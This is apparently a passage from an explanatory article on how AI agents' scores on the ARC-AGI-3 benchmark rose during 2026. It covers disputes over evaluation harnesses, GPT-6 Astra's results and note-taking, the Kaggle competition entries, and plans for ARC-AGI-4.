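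These two results don't support that conclusion very well. tr87 was not one of the three games, so the 97.1% was a success on an unseen game. The results do show that the harness helped very unevenly, though bp35 was also one of the hardest public games for people. The Foundation's other inference, that the frame format did not cause Opus 4.6's 0% on tr87, is sounder, because the model could finish the game from the same text frames.

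*ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's paper, predicts that the best ideas from harness research, if they are general enough, "will end up flowing behind the model API layer". Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Outside researchers first prompted GPT-3 to do this, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1. Under Kamradt's rule, a harness technique would become legitimate once it moved behind the API in the same way.

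### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI argued in July that two such techniques were already available in its API and that the Foundation had not switched them on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) opens with the puzzle of why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

The first setting is retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Before each move, the model generates long private reasoning and then a short reply containing the move. The official harness kept only the replies, so on the next turn the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes.

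The second is compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary, so it can keep what it learned early on. The official harness instead dropped the oldest turns. Its limit left room for at most 42 frames of 4,096 cells each, while a typical public game takes a person hundreds of moves.

With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games roughly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The 7.8% score was for the semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% would overstate the gain as fivefold.

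The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, which are harder. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score. If that ratio held with the new settings, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score. This estimate is rough because the ratio could easily change with the harness.

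OpenAI clearly stood to gain from a higher score, but its explanation is convincing because the settings contain no advice about puzzle games and OpenAI uses them in its own products. ARC Prize first answered that its standard approach kept comparisons between companies fair. Chollet then accepted OpenAI's main point. He said that harnesses made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general API settings were acceptable if they were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and were open to all users. He conceded that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but said he could accept this if testers clearly reported the settings and costs. From September, ARC Prize reported results both with and without such settings.

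### Perfect scores on the public games

Meanwhile, developers had taken existing models close to 100% on the public games. Schema, a specialised harness, reached about 99%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% with a simpler design based on research called PRO-LONG. A program records every move in a log file. The agent looks up the relevant parts of the log and writes its next moves in a second file, and the program checks and plays them. If a move goes wrong, the agent can see this in the log and adjust its plan. In the PRO-LONG research, this approach scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness, WorldModeler, with between a sixth and a quarter of the billed tokens, so elaborate, game-specific machinery was not essential.

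NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on 21 August with AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) running on Opus 5. NVIDIA had built AVO to speed up code for its graphics chips, and the agent tried more than 500 approaches to that task. The main agent repeatedly reviews the information it has, plans, makes a change and tests the result, keeping a lasting memory between rounds. A separate supervisor watches the overall direction and steps in when progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA replaced the task-specific tools and the evaluation but kept the agent. AVO finished all 183 levels and used 12% fewer moves than VISTA, Han and colleagues' system.

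AVO's origin is evidence against the suspicion that only a harness made for these games could beat them. But NVIDIA's headline claim that AVO lifted Opus 5 from 30% to 100% has the same flaw as the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The 30% matches Opus 5's verified score on the semi-private games, while the 100% is for the public ones, so part of the difference comes from the games.

These systems might have done nearly as well on the hidden games, or much worse. Their builders could study the public games, rerun an agent after a failure and adjust it. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts such results as self-reported scores, which the Foundation rarely checks.

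An official scorecard can't show whether an agent was new to the games. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reported a perfect score with a GPT-5.6 agent, backed by an official scorecard. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% on the same games after learning from manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written. This is a useful result about agents teaching one another, but the manuals meant that Gemini was not new to the games.

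## September to December 2026: agents reach the human baseline

The perfect scores on the public games were weak evidence of how a model would do on games its developers couldn't study. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the Foundation published the model's results on the 55 semi-private games the same day. With the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7%, about twice Claude Opus 5's record from July. With the new Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, it scored 99.9%.

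ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness score | Provider Adapter score | Standard harness cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
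| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. All six scores are within about three points of each other, and the order of the top few is probably noise. With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped a lot, but Astra scored twice as high with reasoning off as at the low setting. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

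More reasoning also tended to make a run cheaper. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) explains that the model needed far fewer steps to reach the same result. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also priced the electricity a tester's brain would use at 0.067 cents per game, but a commercial model's price covers much more than electricity, so the $13 is the fairer comparison.

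### Half as many moves as people

In the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The official score doesn't reflect the full lead because each level's score is capped at 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

The baseline that Astra beat is the median for players who finished the level, so it excludes people who got stuck. Astra had one advantage over these players, because the scoring rules don't count thinking and the testers had to stop after 30 minutes. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of a game than people did, though not necessarily less thought.

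Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays within the range of human efficiency, which ARC Prize calls a "more binary-like pattern". Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff hypothesised that action efficiency "would remain a dividing line between humans and AI". They thought an AI might finish a game but would need substantially more exploration than a person. They now say the hypothesis holds only for brute-force methods, like those of the search agents in the 2025 preview.

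An agent could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing efficiently and leaving many levels unfinished. If ARC Prize is right, Astra's score with the Standard harness mostly reflects unfinished levels. Opus 5's results in July are consistent with this, since it usually matched or beat people on the games it newly finished.

The test's design probably makes the pattern stronger. The Foundation left out levels that random play could easily beat and stops agents at five times the human median, so an agent that doesn't understand a level has little chance of finishing it slowly. But the models could still have finished levels anywhere in the wide range between one and five times the baseline.

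### The notation Astra invented

Replays of the runs show Astra taking notes in a shorthand that it made up as it played. The notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

In the game s5i5, which has a rotating hub and coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, one of Astra's notes begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which gives the level and the hub's rotation. The mechanisms' lengths follow. A plan for the same level reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. Another note pairs each operation with the cell to click, so "rotate=(49,18)" means that clicking those coordinates turns the hub. In the game wa30, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying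 nothing and facing west.

A note like this takes a few dozen characters, while a full frame has 4,096 cells. It also records what each control is for, which the May models had failed to work out.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write and execute code. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes the log that serves as the agent's memory. Each entry contains the action number, level, attempt and score, a summary of the agent's plan, the action it chose and the resulting board. With these tools, Astra built a small software library for some games. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize doesn't compare these runs with people's because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

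### How much the harness contributed

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to the comparison that spread most widely after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%. Constantin also pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

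The article's objection to the comparison is right, but its title goes too far, because Astra's result took both a better model and better memory. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the same Standard harness. OpenAI had also tested Sol with retained reasoning and compaction in July. Those settings helped Sol finish all six levels of cd82, a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but it still scored only 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored 99.9% on harder games with the same kind of help.

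With the Provider Adapter, the model's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even when reasoning was off. If the model produces no hidden reasoning in that mode, there is none to retain, so most of the gain presumably came from keeping more of the game's history, through compaction and a longer conversation.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to choose what to record, which makes it the fairer comparison between companies. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to how customers use it. On the 167 pairings of game and reasoning level that were solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. ARC Prize reported that runs with the adapter were about 3.66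 times as fast.

### OpenAI's AGI claim and the replies

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that "it might be about this model" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but did not call the model AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Much of what people learn lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of the benchmark's games. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it did not change its criteria after seeing the score.

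ARC Prize doesn't press the stronger argument in its post, which rests on its belief that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Astra fell well short of doing that, however narrow or broad the games are.

Chollet was still impressed. According to Pixel Magazine, he said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his AGI forecast earlier. He had named no date for ARC-AGI-3 in his launch interviews, but he had given one earlier. In a Hacker News thread with comments by intenex, one user dismissed a forecast of "about a year" as an offhand remark. Another replied that Chollet had written in February that he expected saturation in "about one year", and that scores would rise fast if big labs targeted the benchmark directly. Astra reached 99.9% about seven months after Chollet's February post. It is as hard to tell from outside whether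 OpenAI had targeted the benchmark as it was with Anthropic and Opus 5.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built them. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The 37-point gap between the harnesses is some reason to doubt that the ability is robust. Astra often could not continue a game from a page of notes, as a person who has worked out the rules usually can.

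Marcus also complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system works. Astra's shorthand notes are good evidence that it can write down a symbolic model and use it, but much weaker evidence about the computation inside the network, which may look nothing like them.

Walsh, one of the experts Information Age interviewed, said that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", a specific part of AGI, and doubted that any single test could measure all of AGI. ARC Prize presumably agrees, since it has always planned a series of tests.

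### Scores in December

ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%, using the Provider Adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with the Standard harness:

| Model | Developer | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | 62.7% | 99.9% |
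| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Argon gained almost 48 points from the Provider Adapter, more than either version of Astra. This is good evidence that the adapter doesn't just suit OpenAI's models. It also means that adapter scores are no longer much use for judging which model is better, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon are 2.5 points apart with the adapter. The Standard harness still separates them by more than 20 points, although it partly measures how well a model takes notes.

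Even a score of 100% doesn't strictly meet the Foundation's definition of beating the benchmark, because commercial models play only half of the 110 private games.

### The offline competition

The competition ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entries had limited hardware and no internet access, so teams couldn't use Astra or Fable and needed a downloadable model that fit on the machine provided. Unlike the frontier models in the official tests, entries could also use harnesses made for these games. Their scores therefore don't belong in either column of the table above.

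Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came second. Tufa Labs had also won the first milestone prize, for the best open-source entry up to 30 June. ARC Prize describes that entry, The Duck, as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The Duck had little in common with StochasticGoose, the company's winning entry in the 2025 preview, which tried likely actions until something worked.

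No one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. At the launch, The Decoder had described the prize money as an offer to any AI that matches untrained humans. Matching them means scoring 100% on the official scale, so the winner was about 27 points short.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, explains how another leading entry worked. The agent is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source language model, and runs in Codex, software for coding agents. It plays roughly as follows:

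1. It forms a hypothesis about one of the game's rules and tests it with a short batch of actions.
2. It writes the result to a file. It keeps confirmed rules, hypotheses that it has ruled out, and scripts that it may want to use again.
3. When the conversation outgrows what the model can read at once, the agent continues in a new one and picks up the files.

The agent stores everything it learns during a game in the conversation and these files. It doesn't retrain its network on the test games, which StochasticGoose did, and it has no trained policy for exploring. A list of rejected hypotheses is a simple remedy for indecision like GPT-5.5's.

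Much of the work went into fitting the model on the one graphics card the contest allowed, which had 96 gigabytes of memory. The model has 176 billion parameters, which would take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. It consists partly of "experts", sub-networks of which only some are active at a time. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the rest at three bits per parameter, and then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. Even the full model would need only about 66 gigabytes if every parameter were stored at three bits.

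The system also had nine hours to play all its games, so speed mattered. It moved part of the model's record of earlier text into the computer's main memory and preserved each session while the agent ran its tools, so the model didn't have to reprocess the same history. A small helper model, trained on records of earlier play, predicted the next few words, and the large model checked them. After six hours, one version switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

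The best version scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. That is higher than Tufa Labs' winning score, but the two aren't comparable because Kaggle decides final rankings on separate data. Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for the performance.

Progress was even faster in the competition's older track, which uses the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Chen won it with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and four teams passed the 85% threshold for that track's grand prize. Across the two tracks, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries.

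### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after ARC-AGI-3, which fits the yearly schedule Chollet described in March. In September, ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities. By December it had settled on the "invention gap", its term for tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas.

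It may be hard to design tasks that clearly fall on the far side of that gap. Faisal reports that the organisers think AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Their examples are OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They think these proofs drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. But mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and many would say they had lacked a new idea. ARC-AGI-4 will need a way to distinguish invention from a very thorough search, and to score invention as objectively as the Foundation now counts moves.
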